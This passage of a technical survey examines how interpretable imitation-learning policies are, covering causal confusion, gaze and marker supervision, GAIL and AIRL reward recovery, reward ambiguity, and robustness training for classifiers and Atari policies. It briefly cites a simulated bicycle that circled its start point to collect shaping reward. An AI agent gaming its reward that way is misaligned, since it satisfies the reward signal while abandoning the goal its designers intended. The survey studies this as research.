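The team then checked whether the summary still held information about the previous action. A new network could recover that action no better from the summary and the current action together than from the current action alone. This shows that the policy no longer relies on information about its previous action beyond what the current action reveals. An engineer still doesn't know what the policy responds to instead. If a knee now bends at the right moment, the policy could be responding to the other leg, the tilt of the body or something else that varies with them.

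### Asking the demonstrator what matters

Since actions don't contain the reasons for them, two projects from 2025 collect further information from the demonstrator. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses an eye tracker to record where the demonstrator looks. Software turns the gaze points from just before, during and just after each frame into a soft mask over the image. The policy is then trained to predict the demonstrator's action and to make the activity in the last image-processing layer of its network strongest where the demonstrator looked. The policy needs no eye tracker when it runs.

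The team recorded 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. Averaged over the games, GABRIL scored 13.0 per cent above plain cloning on the normal screens and 27.1 per cent above it when the screens also displayed the previous action. (The 179 per cent in the paper's abstract is a comparison of GABRIL's gain with those of rival methods.) GABRIL did not help in every game. In the driving simulator, it improved on cloning by 8.2 per cent on routes from the training data and 8.5 per cent on unseen routes, but only one model was trained per method. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem, which arises over time and not across the image.

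The GABRIL paper also claims that the trained policies are highly interpretable, because anyone can display the activity map while the policy drives. The evidence is two moments from one left turn, in which the map covers an approaching bicycle and other relevant objects, while a plain clone's map is harder to interpret. The performance gains are better supported than this claim. GABRIL trains the map to resemble human gaze, so the resemblance is not independent evidence that the policy brakes because of the bicycle. The layers after the map could still base the action on a weakly highlighted area. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the bicycle from the image and see whether the action changes. Gaze is also an imperfect record of human reasons, and the paper concedes that experts sometimes look at distractions.

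Dai and colleagues ask people to point out what matters. In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl, so the robot may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl. To prevent this, the teacher sticks a small printed marker on the cup so that a camera can track its position, and says things like "pick up the cup" during the demonstration. The policy must encode the marker's position in its internal summary. Software finds the objects that the teacher marked or mentioned and blacks out the rest of the image. A second network then learns to produce the same summary from the full image, so the robot can work without markers or speech.

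Ten people tested the method by teaching a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each gave an average of about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers trained each kind of policy on seven minutes of pooled data. Across nine test arrangements and three training runs, the policy with markers and speech succeeded more than 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for plain cloning. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so complete beginners might do less well.

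In a simulated task, the method also almost always picked up a block from the middle of a table, where the block had never been in the demonstrations, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. This result may be partly due to extra training images of randomly arranged scenes, which included block positions but no demonstrated actions.

An engineer learns more from this remedy than from the gaze method. Part of the policy's internal summary is an estimate of the cup's position in ordinary coordinates, so she can compare it with the true position. The comparison doesn't show whether the arm's movement depends on that estimate, because the policy also receives other learned features and the robot's joint angles. The tests on the real robot provide some evidence, because the researchers moved the bowl and other distracting objects away from their usual places, and a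 policy that needed them there would have failed.

The method also assumes that people act only on the features they point out. A driver may mark the pedestrian but not the wet road that also made her brake early. The software would then black out the wet road, though it was one of her reasons, and the policy would have to rely on something else in its place.

### Reasons that change during a run

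Even a complete list of the expert's reasons can mislead if it covers the whole run, because the reasons can change along the way. The car's speed and distance to the pedestrian matter as it approaches the crosswalk, but once it has stopped, the relevant fact is whether she has reached the other side. De Haan and colleagues select one list of causes for the entire task, and Pfrommer and colleagues explicitly assume that the causes stay the same over time. Without that assumption, Pfrommer and colleagues would have to intervene in the middle of a run, which they consider unrealistic for most real systems.

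Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations*, build a policy that produces a new causal graph at every step. The graph has one node per state variable and per action, and arrows for the influences between them. Letting every step have its own unrelated graph would need too much data, so the network learns a small number $M$ of template graphs $\mathcal{G}^i$ and mixes them:

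$$\mathcal{G}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_t^i\,\mathcal{G}^i$$

The weights $\alpha_t^i$ depend on the states so far, and the training setup pushes them towards 0 or 1, so each step in effect uses one template. The experiments use three templates, which for medical records are meant to match the stages of an illness. The network must pass information about the state along the arrows of the current graph before it predicts an action. A discriminator helps train the policy, as in GAIL.

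To test the graphs, the researchers used simulated oscillators whose true connections they knew. They scored the method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method scored between 0.91 and 0.98 when the connections were fixed. When the connections changed over time, the score fell to 0.82 for 5 oscillators, 0.78 for 10 and 0.72 for 50, still higher than any alternative. Producing graphs barely reduced accuracy on records of sepsis treatment, where the policy predicted 98.17 per cent of actions correctly, against 98.18 per cent for the same network without graphs.

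Zhao and colleagues say that their graphs describe what the policy uses, not what causes what in the real world. They draw an arrow from a variable to an action if the variable improves the prediction of that action. By this definition, the graph should have an arrow from the dashboard light to the brake, which would correctly show that the policy relies on a false cue but would not fix the policy. The oscillator test instead compares the graphs with the true connections in the simulated system, so a policy that relied on a false cue and displayed it accurately would score lower.

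The graphs also leave out the influence of the previous action, which is the cue behind the copycat problem. The part of the network that predicts an action receives that action's previous value directly rather than through the graph, and the graph cannot contain an arrow from an action to itself. The accuracy on the sepsis records was measured by showing the policy the expert's real history at every step, and a policy that merely repeats the last treatment can do well on such a test. A doctor reading the graph for one decision could not tell how much the policy was responding to the patient and how much it was continuing what the previous doctor had prescribed.

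## How much of the expert's goal adversarial imitation recovers

Demonstrations might reveal what the expert was trying to achieve even if they don't settle which cues the expert used. *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, describes inverse reinforcement learning as interpretable because it recovers a reward, and describes GAIL as combining the strengths of inverse reinforcement learning and cloning. The claim about interpretability is hard to defend for GAIL. The discriminator's scores act as a kind of reward during training, but once the policy matches the expert, an ideal discriminator gives every action the same score.

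### How GAIL trains a policy

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why anyone should infer a reward if the aim is only to act like the expert. They describe a policy by its visit frequencies, meaning how often it reaches each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Each policy has its own set of visit frequencies, so a learner that matches the expert's frequencies has copied the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon prove that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to bringing the learner's frequencies close to the expert's. A learner can therefore be trained to match the expert's frequencies directly, without first inferring a reward.

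It can't simply compare two tables of frequencies, because most possible state-action pairs never occur in a finite set of demonstrations. An exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. GAIL uses a discriminator network to estimate the difference instead. Let $D(s,a)$ be the probability, according to the discriminator, that a pair comes from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the pair is the learner's.) Training repeats three steps:

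1. The current policy runs in the environment, and the program records its state-action pairs.
2. The program adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to increase $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This pushes scores up on the expert's pairs and down on the learner's.
3. The program adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward. A limit on the size of each update keeps noisy estimates from changing the policy too much.

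Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts on known rewards, then hid those rewards from the learners. On the humanoid robot, GAIL performed as well as the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a reaching arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true rewards. These results show that GAIL copies behaviour well, but not that it recovers the hidden rewards.

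### The best possible discriminator

For a fixed learner, each state-action pair contributes its own term to the discriminator's objective:

$$\rho_E\log D + \rho_\pi\log(1-D)$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the expert's and the learner's frequencies for that pair. The term is largest where its derivative is zero, which means $\rho_E/D = \rho_\pi/(1-D)$. Solving for $D$ gives the best discriminator:

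$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Suppose the recordings contain only one situation, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and only two actions. The expert brakes 80 per cent of the time and drives on 20 per cent of the time. The best discriminator's scores then depend on how often the learner brakes:

| Learner brakes | $D^*$ for braking | $D^*$ for driving on |
|---|---|---|
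| 50% of the time | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| 90% of the time | 0.471 | 0.667 |
| 80% of the time | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the top row, the reward in step 3 is 0.96 for braking and 0.34 for driving on, so the learner starts to brake more. If it overshoots to 90 per cent, driving on gets the higher score, although the expert's goal hasn't changed. The scores measure how the learner currently differs from the expert. When the two match, $D^*$ is 0.5 for everything, as it would be if the expert aimed at pedestrians and the learner had matched that. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Once the learner matches the expert, whatever training has captured about the expert is in the policy network.

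Trained discriminators depart from this ideal. They are trained on samples rather than the true frequencies, and with camera images hardly any frame occurs twice. A flexible network could learn to recognise the recorded frames and score them highly even if the learner already drives exactly like the expert. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator that scores whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor training signal. The discriminator also changes only a little at a time while the policy keeps changing, so its scores may partly reflect the learner's earlier behaviour.

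Sometimes the learner never comes close to matching the expert. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) reports that GAIL performed poorly with image inputs even on the simplest task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and did no better than random on another, in which a one-legged robot has to stand. In such cases the discriminator's scores probably stay uneven, but that wouldn't mean they describe the expert's goal, because any visible difference is enough to tell the expert's images from the learner's, even one unrelated to the task. If a trained discriminator scores braking higher than continuing to drive, an engineer doesn't know whether this reflects the expert's preference, the learner's remaining errors or memorised frames.

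### Different rewards with the same best policy

Inverse reinforcement learning does produce an explicit reward, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a large family of them. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

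where $s'$ is the next state. The best policy stays the same. To see why, add up the extra reward over a run. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and the second, after discounting, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens at every later step. Over a long run only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the starting state is fixed before the policy acts.

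Suppose the potential is −10 whenever the car stands at the crosswalk line and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The new reward then subtracts 10 when the car stops at the line and adds 10 when it drives off. If every run starts and ends away from the line, these amounts cancel, so a car that did best by stopping for pedestrians still does. But someone reading the new reward would see a penalty for stopping at crosswalks or, if the potential were +10 instead, a bonus for stopping and a penalty for leaving. No number of recordings of this driver could show which version is right.

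Some changes to a reward alter which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move in the right direction also gains 3, the cyclist scores more by riding in circles than by going to the goal. Klassen quotes an experiment in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential prevents this by subtracting on the way back the reward it added on the way out. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

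How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, and analyse the consequences for different uses. An engineer who only wants a policy for the same street can train on either version of the crosswalk reward, but one version penalises stopping and the other encourages it, so they aren't interchangeable for someone who wants to know what the driver cares about.

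### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues set out to remove these potentials because they can make the inferred reward misleading when the environment changes. Suppose an inferred reward for braking includes the potential of the state that braking led to during training. On an icy road, braking leads to a different state, but the reward still includes the old potential. The extra terms no longer cancel, so the best policy under the inferred reward may not be the one the driver would want.

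Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps GAIL's contest between policy and discriminator but gives the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The program inserts the known value of $\pi(a\mid s)$, the learner's probability of choosing the action, so the discriminator has to learn only $g$, which should become the reward, and $h$, which should absorb any potential.

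When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere. But because the formula contains the policy's own probability, $D=0.5$ now requires $e^f$ to equal that probability. In the two-action example, $f$ is $\ln 0.8=-0.22$ for braking and $\ln 0.2=-1.61$ for driving on. The discriminator therefore still contains information about the expert, but only the expert's policy in another form. Whether that information reveals a goal depends on how training divides $f$ between $g$ and $h$.

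Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, under fairly strict conditions. The expert must choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-term value, so bad actions are rare but always possible. The true reward must depend only on the state, and an action taken in a given state must always lead to the same next state. Chains of links must also join all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Otherwise $g$ could include a potential that differs between unconnected groups of states.

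The crosswalk example violates at least one of these conditions, because the pedestrian may or may not step out after the same action by the car. A driver's dislike of hard braking may violate another, because that part of the reward depends on the action unless the state includes the car's deceleration.

In small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when $g$ could depend only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, it included a potential as well, and a policy trained on it in a world with different transitions did only slightly better than random. In another experiment, the researchers moved the walls of a simple maze after training. Only policies trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The others tended to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

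In a harder test, Fu and colleagues took a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With a new policy trained on AIRL's reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −58.8, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. AIRL had therefore recovered something about moving forwards that didn't depend on the original gait, although training on its reward worked much less well than training on the true one. Restricting the reward to states can also hurt ordinary imitation. On another running robot, it lowered AIRL's score from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

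These experiments are better evidence that the method recovered a goal than close imitation would be, because copying the old movements fails when the maze or the robot changes. They are weaker evidence on whether a person can understand the reward. For the maze, the researchers could draw $g$ as a map and see where the reward was high, but for the robot, $g$ is a network that takes many measurements of the body at once. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that rewards from inverse reinforcement learning are still hard to interpret, and use a temporal logic formula as the discriminator instead.

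### What later theorems prove

A reward is identifiable if the data determine it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study experts who choose at random in the way that AIRL assumes, and characterise every reward that fits a given policy in a given environment. With the strength of the randomness set to 1, these rewards have the form

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

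where $V$ can be any bounded function of the state. Even someone who knew the expert's policy exactly would still be free to choose $V$, and every choice would give a reward for which that policy is the best one. The terms in $V$ have the same structure as the potentials in the 1999 result, with the signs reversed.

Cao and colleagues show that the ambiguity shrinks to a constant if the same reward produces behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. Each environment gives an equation with its own $V$, and the true reward has to satisfy both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second alter the reward in exactly the same way, because the change then doesn't show in either environment.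 For the crosswalk, an engineer could record the same driver on dry and icy roads, but she would have to assume that the driver weighs safety against delay the same way on both, which the recordings can't confirm.

The paper also generalises Fu and colleagues' result by giving conditions for identifying rewards that don't depend on the action. AIRL's guarantee doesn't conflict with the general impossibility result because it excludes most candidate rewards by assumption. An engineer who uses AIRL to learn a driver's goal therefore needs a separate reason to believe that assumption.

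Work from 2026 has extended the theory without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions. In a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to potentials and up to changes on state-action pairs that optimal behaviour has no chance of reaching. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two rewards that produce the same behaviour also produce the same data, so no method that uses only those data can distinguish them. The note describes two conventions for selecting a single reward, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, but neither adds evidence about what the driver wants.

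Real recordings are less informative than the theory assumes. In these models the expert takes even a disastrous action with some tiny probability, so with unlimited data, how often the expert makes such mistakes would help determine how bad they are. But an ordinary set of driving demonstrations contains no collisions with pedestrians, so a penalty of a thousand for hitting one would fit the data about as well as a penalty of a million, even though the two could lead to different decisions in an emergency.

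*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to infer an expert's reward when the expert is responding to another player. It aims to find a reward that would lead to nearly the same best responses, rather than recover the exact one. Even this weaker aim can be impossible if the learner has observed only one fixed pair of policies. For example, a pedestrian who has only met cautious drivers may give little indication of how she would respond to an aggressive one.

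### Codes for styles of driving

Some researchers have tried to make adversarial imitation more readable without recovering a reward. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, start from the fact that demonstrations often mix several styles. They give the policy an extra input $c$, a code that the program draws at random before each run and then holds fixed. Since the policy could simply ignore the code, they add a network $Q$ that guesses the code from the states and actions, and they train the policy to make the guess easy. The quantity they increase is

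$$L = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid s,a)] + H(c)$$

where $H(c)$ measures how uncertain the code is before anyone sees the behaviour. With two equally likely codes, $L$ is 0 if $Q$ always assigns each code a probability of one half, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if $Q$ is always certain and right.

In a racing simulator, the team recorded 80 short drives in which a person overtook another car on the left or on the right. They gave the policy two codes and no labels. After training, one code made the car pass on the left and the other on the right. The network $Q$ sorted 81.9 per cent of the expert's own state-action pairs into the correct style, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, 55.4 per cent for a standard clustering method and 90.8 per cent for an image classifier. On a similar task with inside and outside lanes on a bend, $Q$ sorted almost all the pairs correctly.

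Plain GAIL passed the other car on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, which matched neither of the expert's ways of overtaking. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is the discriminator, which scores one state-action pair at a time. A policy can then match most of the pairs from both styles without completing a manoeuvre the expert would recognise. This is another reason not to treat a high discriminator score as a sign that the policy shares the expert's intention.

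The codes help a person predict something about the whole policy, because anyone who knows which code is active can expect the car to pass on a particular side. But the researchers chose recordings with exactly two styles and supplied two codes, and people had to look at the resulting paths to name the codes. If the recordings didn't fall into two clear styles, the codes might divide the drives by something that has no name. A code also doesn't explain why the driver preferred the left. The policy received its own two previous actions as inputs, which are the cue behind the copycat problem, and the code doesn't show how heavily the policy relied on them.

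The paper's best driving performance is separate evidence, because it came from policies that had no codes and received an additional reward for speed. On a full track, the car averaged a distance of 1,226.68 before a collision, compared with 1,203.51 for the human driver. These policies were also trained with a discriminator that outputs an unlimited score instead of a probability, and its training widens the gap between the average scores of expert and learner. The discriminator therefore no longer settles at 0.5, but the underlying problem remains. Once the learner matches the expert, the two averages are equal under every scoring function, so training does not favor a function that reflects the expert's goal.

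### Scores for parts of an image

A discriminator for images usually gives the whole image one score. *Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) proposes PatchAIL, whose discriminator scores many small patches separately. PatchAIL combines the patch scores into a reward for the policy and can project them onto the image as a heat map. The researchers displayed such maps for seven simulated control tasks and four Atari games. They report that PatchAIL outperformed the methods they compared it with and that its discriminator covered the important parts of the image more completely.

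Other teams have since reached similar performance by other means. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) compares the expert and the learner through compressed summaries of the images. Its final performance on 13 control tasks was comparable to PatchAIL's, and it took much less computing time. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* found that PatchAIL nearly doubled GAIL's training time and memory use on the pole task. It also shows attention maps from its own method that highlight the joints of the simulated body. Patch scores therefore don't seem necessary for good imitation, and PatchAIL is not the only method whose maps highlight sensible body parts. The case for spending the extra time and memory on patch scores depends on whether people learn something useful from the heat maps.

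The way discriminators work limits what engineers can learn from the maps. The derivation of the best discriminator applies roughly to each patch, so a patch gets a low score if it looks more like the learner's images than the expert's. Suppose the learner stops a metre past the line at the crosswalk. The patches around the line would get low scores, which helps an engineer see what the learner is still getting wrong. Once the learner stops in the right place, an ideal map would be uniform, although the pedestrian is still the reason for stopping. The map also comes from the discriminator, not the policy, so it doesn't show what made the car brake.

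## Whether training against attacks makes a policy easier to read

Robustness training teaches a network to withstand inputs altered to make it fail. It might also make the network easier to interpret. This idea comes from image classification, where robust networks seemed to rely on features that people can see. Studies of game-playing policies give less reason to expect this benefit.

### The hope from image classifiers

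A classifier's input gradient gives, for each pixel, the change in the output if that pixel became slightly brighter. Displayed as an image, it is one of the simplest saliency maps. For an ordinary network, it looks like noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that after robustness training, the gradient follows features that people notice, such as the edges of objects. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same property in classifiers made robust in a different way. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, showed that training classifiers to have such gradients made them more robust. These findings fitted the idea that robustness training makes a network rely less on faint patterns and more on visible shapes.

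The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that the early evidence was mostly pictures. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) later measured the effect and found that gradients look most natural at an intermediate level of robustness and less natural beyond it.

There is also a mathematical reason for the cleaner pictures that has little to do with human vision. Suppose that near some image the network's output $f(x)$ is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w_i$, and an attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker does most damage by moving every input the full distance in the harmful direction, so

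$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} |f(x+\delta)-f(x)| = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Because the weights are also the gradient, training against such attacks penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which tends to push small entries to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-layer networks, in the limit of unlimited data, very wide networks and ever smaller attacks. If the attacks were restricted by the overall length of the change instead, the penalty would be the gradient's ordinary length, which doesn't favour zeros in the same way. A sparse map may therefore reflect the kind of attack the engineers chose.

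The same formula shows why robustness training may not fix causal confusion. When pedestrians and brake lights always appeared together, every linear policy whose two weights added up to 1 fitted the recordings. Robustness training would discourage the policy (2, −1), because its absolute weights add up to 3. But it would not favor (1, 0), which responds to the pedestrian, over (0, 1), which responds to the brake lights, because the absolute weights add up to 1 for both. The policy would probably also keep using a bright dashboard light as a cue, because a faint change to the image can't make the light look off.

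*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) gives the best recent support for the hope that training against attacks makes a policy easier to read. The researchers compared ordinary and robust classifiers on three sets of images. Robustness training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels in all three, and the maps changed less when they added random noise to the image. But the maps became more likely to change when the output hardly did. A smoothing step inside the network partly fixed this.

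Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated gradient maps on a five-point scale. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 for ordinary networks to 2.99 for robust ones, and to 3.33 with smoothing. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 with robustness training alone. But the students did not have to predict what the classifier would do. On both image sets in the study, the robust networks, which the students trusted more, were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. A separate test of whether the highlighted pixels drive the output found only a small improvement on one of these sets and none on the other.

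Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four robust classifiers with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example because one classified an image as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time on the images where it disagreed with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched those individual choices at least 85 per cent of the time.

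The figure of one half is weaker evidence against robust classifiers than it seems, because the test guaranteed it. Whichever category a person chose, one classifier of the pair agreed and the other disagreed, so the four scores had to average 50 per cent. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. These images were still unusually hard for robust networks, and the comparison did not include ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with small images, in which people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Robustness training may therefore bring a classifier closer to human judgement while leaving a considerable gap. *Solving adversarial examples requires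 solving exponential misalignment* (2026) adds that, after a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

### Robustness training for policies

For a cloned policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, robustness training changes the objective from matching the expert on the recorded observation to matching the expert on the worst nearby one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),a)\right]$$

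Here $s$ is a recorded observation, $a$ is the expert's action, and $\delta$ is a change to the observation that alters each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The inner step searches for the change that makes the policy's action differ most from the expert's, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that difference.

The policies in the studies below learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, so they had no expert to match. Their networks estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy picks the action with the highest value, $a^*(s)$. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the penalty that the robust versions add to the training loss:

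$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_s \max_{z}\Big[\max_{b\neq a^*} Q_\theta(z,b)-Q_\theta(z,a^*)\Big]$$

where $a^*$ is short for $a^*(s)$, $z$ runs over all the altered versions of $s$ within the bound, and $b$ runs over the other actions. Suppose that at the crosswalk braking has a value of 10 and driving on has a value of 7. On the worst altered image, braking drops to 8 and driving on rises to 9. That image adds $9-8=1$ to the penalty, and training pushes the number down until braking keeps its lead.

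A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps a network choose correctly on ordinary inputs but that a tiny change to the input can erase or reverse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) takes this idea from research on classifiers and describes such features as incomprehensible to people. If that is right and the penalty removes them, the remaining features should be easier to recognise.

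### What changed in game-playing policies

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared ordinary and robust policies on four Atari games by blacking out one pixel at a time. For each pixel, the method finds the action the policy chooses with that pixel blacked out, then measures how much lower the policy rates that action than its original choice on the intact screen. A pixel scores zero if blacking it out doesn't change the chosen action.

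The robust policies' maps were much more concentrated, as measured by the sum of the scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This measure equals $\sqrt{k}$ if $k$ pixels matter equally and the others don't matter. In Pong, it fell from 49.8 for the ordinary policy to 1.95 for the robust one, or from about 2,480 equally important pixels to about four.

Adversarial training did not consistently shift the policy's sensitivity to more sensible parts of the screen. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was sensitive to several rows of pixels in an area the player can't reach. The robust policy lost that sensitivity but became sensitive to a column of pixels elsewhere. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the ordinary policy was sensitive to pixels where the player moves. The robust policy's sensitive pixels were sparser but formed a regular grid. Korkmaz suggests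 that the training separated the policy's weak points from the features relevant to playing well.

In BankHeist, both policies were sensitive to a similar patch of the screen, which the study links to the fuel gauge. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so a person would want the policy to respond to the gauge. The study counts this sensitivity among the vulnerabilities that survived training, but it is also one of the easiest features to explain. A policy can therefore be sensitive to a small change and still be easy to understand. Blacking out a pixel can also be a much larger change than the one the training guarded against in these experiments, which was one step on a brightness scale of 255.

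In the 2022 study, Korkmaz tested whether ordinary and robust policies share weaknesses. The study defines a high-sensitivity direction as a pattern of small changes that greatly reduces a policy's total reward when added to every observation, although random noise of the same size does little harm. Korkmaz found such patterns using ordinary policies and applied them to robust ones. The table shows the loss in score, where 100 per cent means the policy did as badly as if it had always chosen the worst action.

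| Robust policy's game | Random noise | Pattern from an ordinary policy in the same game | Pattern from an ordinary policy in another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
| Pong | 1.9% | 100% | 65.9% |
| BankHeist | 6.1% | 75.8% | 24.1% |

Robustness training did not remove the policies' dependence on these patterns. But these numbers do not establish the paper's conclusion that the two kinds of policy share the "exact same" directions, because a pattern can harm two policies without being the worst one for either. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy lost at least 64.9 per cent of its score to patterns from its own game, so the robust policy seems to have been less affected there.

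Some of the patterns also had a consistent effect on ordinary policies. In CrazyClimber, 70.8 per cent of the changed decisions switched to the same action. A comparable pattern at the crosswalk would push the car towards driving on in many scenes. Korkmaz takes this consistency as evidence that the pattern matches a feature the policy uses to choose that action, which is more plausible than if the decisions had changed at random. But the result doesn't identify the feature in terms a driver would understand.

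The 2024 study combined each policy's sensitivities from many moments of play into one map. The robust policies' sensitivity was concentrated in small, separate patches, in different places from the ordinary policies'. This is compatible with the shared weaknesses found in 2022, because a policy can be most sensitive in one place and still be vulnerable in another. Korkmaz also tracked the size of the gradient over time in three games. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it varied much more for the robust policy than for the ordinary one. An engineer who inspected a robust policy when its sensitivity was low could therefore miss a sudden jump a few frames later.

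### What a sensitivity map leaves out

These studies are evidence against the idea that robustness training simply removes the strange features and leaves the sensible ones, but they don't show that robust policies are harder to understand overall. Sensitivity maps are good at finding places where a small change has a large effect. A policy that recognises a pedestrian from her whole outline may not react to the loss of any single pixel, so she could be missing from the map even though she is why the car brakes. Robustness training might make a policy rely more on such large features without these maps showing it.

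A map also shows where the policy is sensitive, but not how it responds. If the map highlights the fuel gauge, a reader knows that the gauge matters at that moment, but not at what fuel level the policy heads for safety. To find out, an engineer would have to change the gauge reading while keeping the rest of the screen the same, and record the actions.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that saliency studies of policies also tend to show pictures of one agent in a few chosen situations and leave viewers to interpret them by eye. *ARB4WM* (2026) instead covers parts of the image in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, and computes how much of the policy's sensitivity falls on the target and how widely it spreads. For one agent, sensitivity stayed around the arm and target under several kinds of attack. For another,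 some attacks moved it to the background. The comparison covers a single frame, with and without attacks on the image, so it doesn't measure the effect of robustness training.

The same numbers could help compare an ordinary policy with a robust one, but a simulatability test that uses the same kind of explanation for both would be more direct. The ratings that Bhusal and colleagues collected can't replace this test, even for classifiers.

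### Opponents that win without playing well

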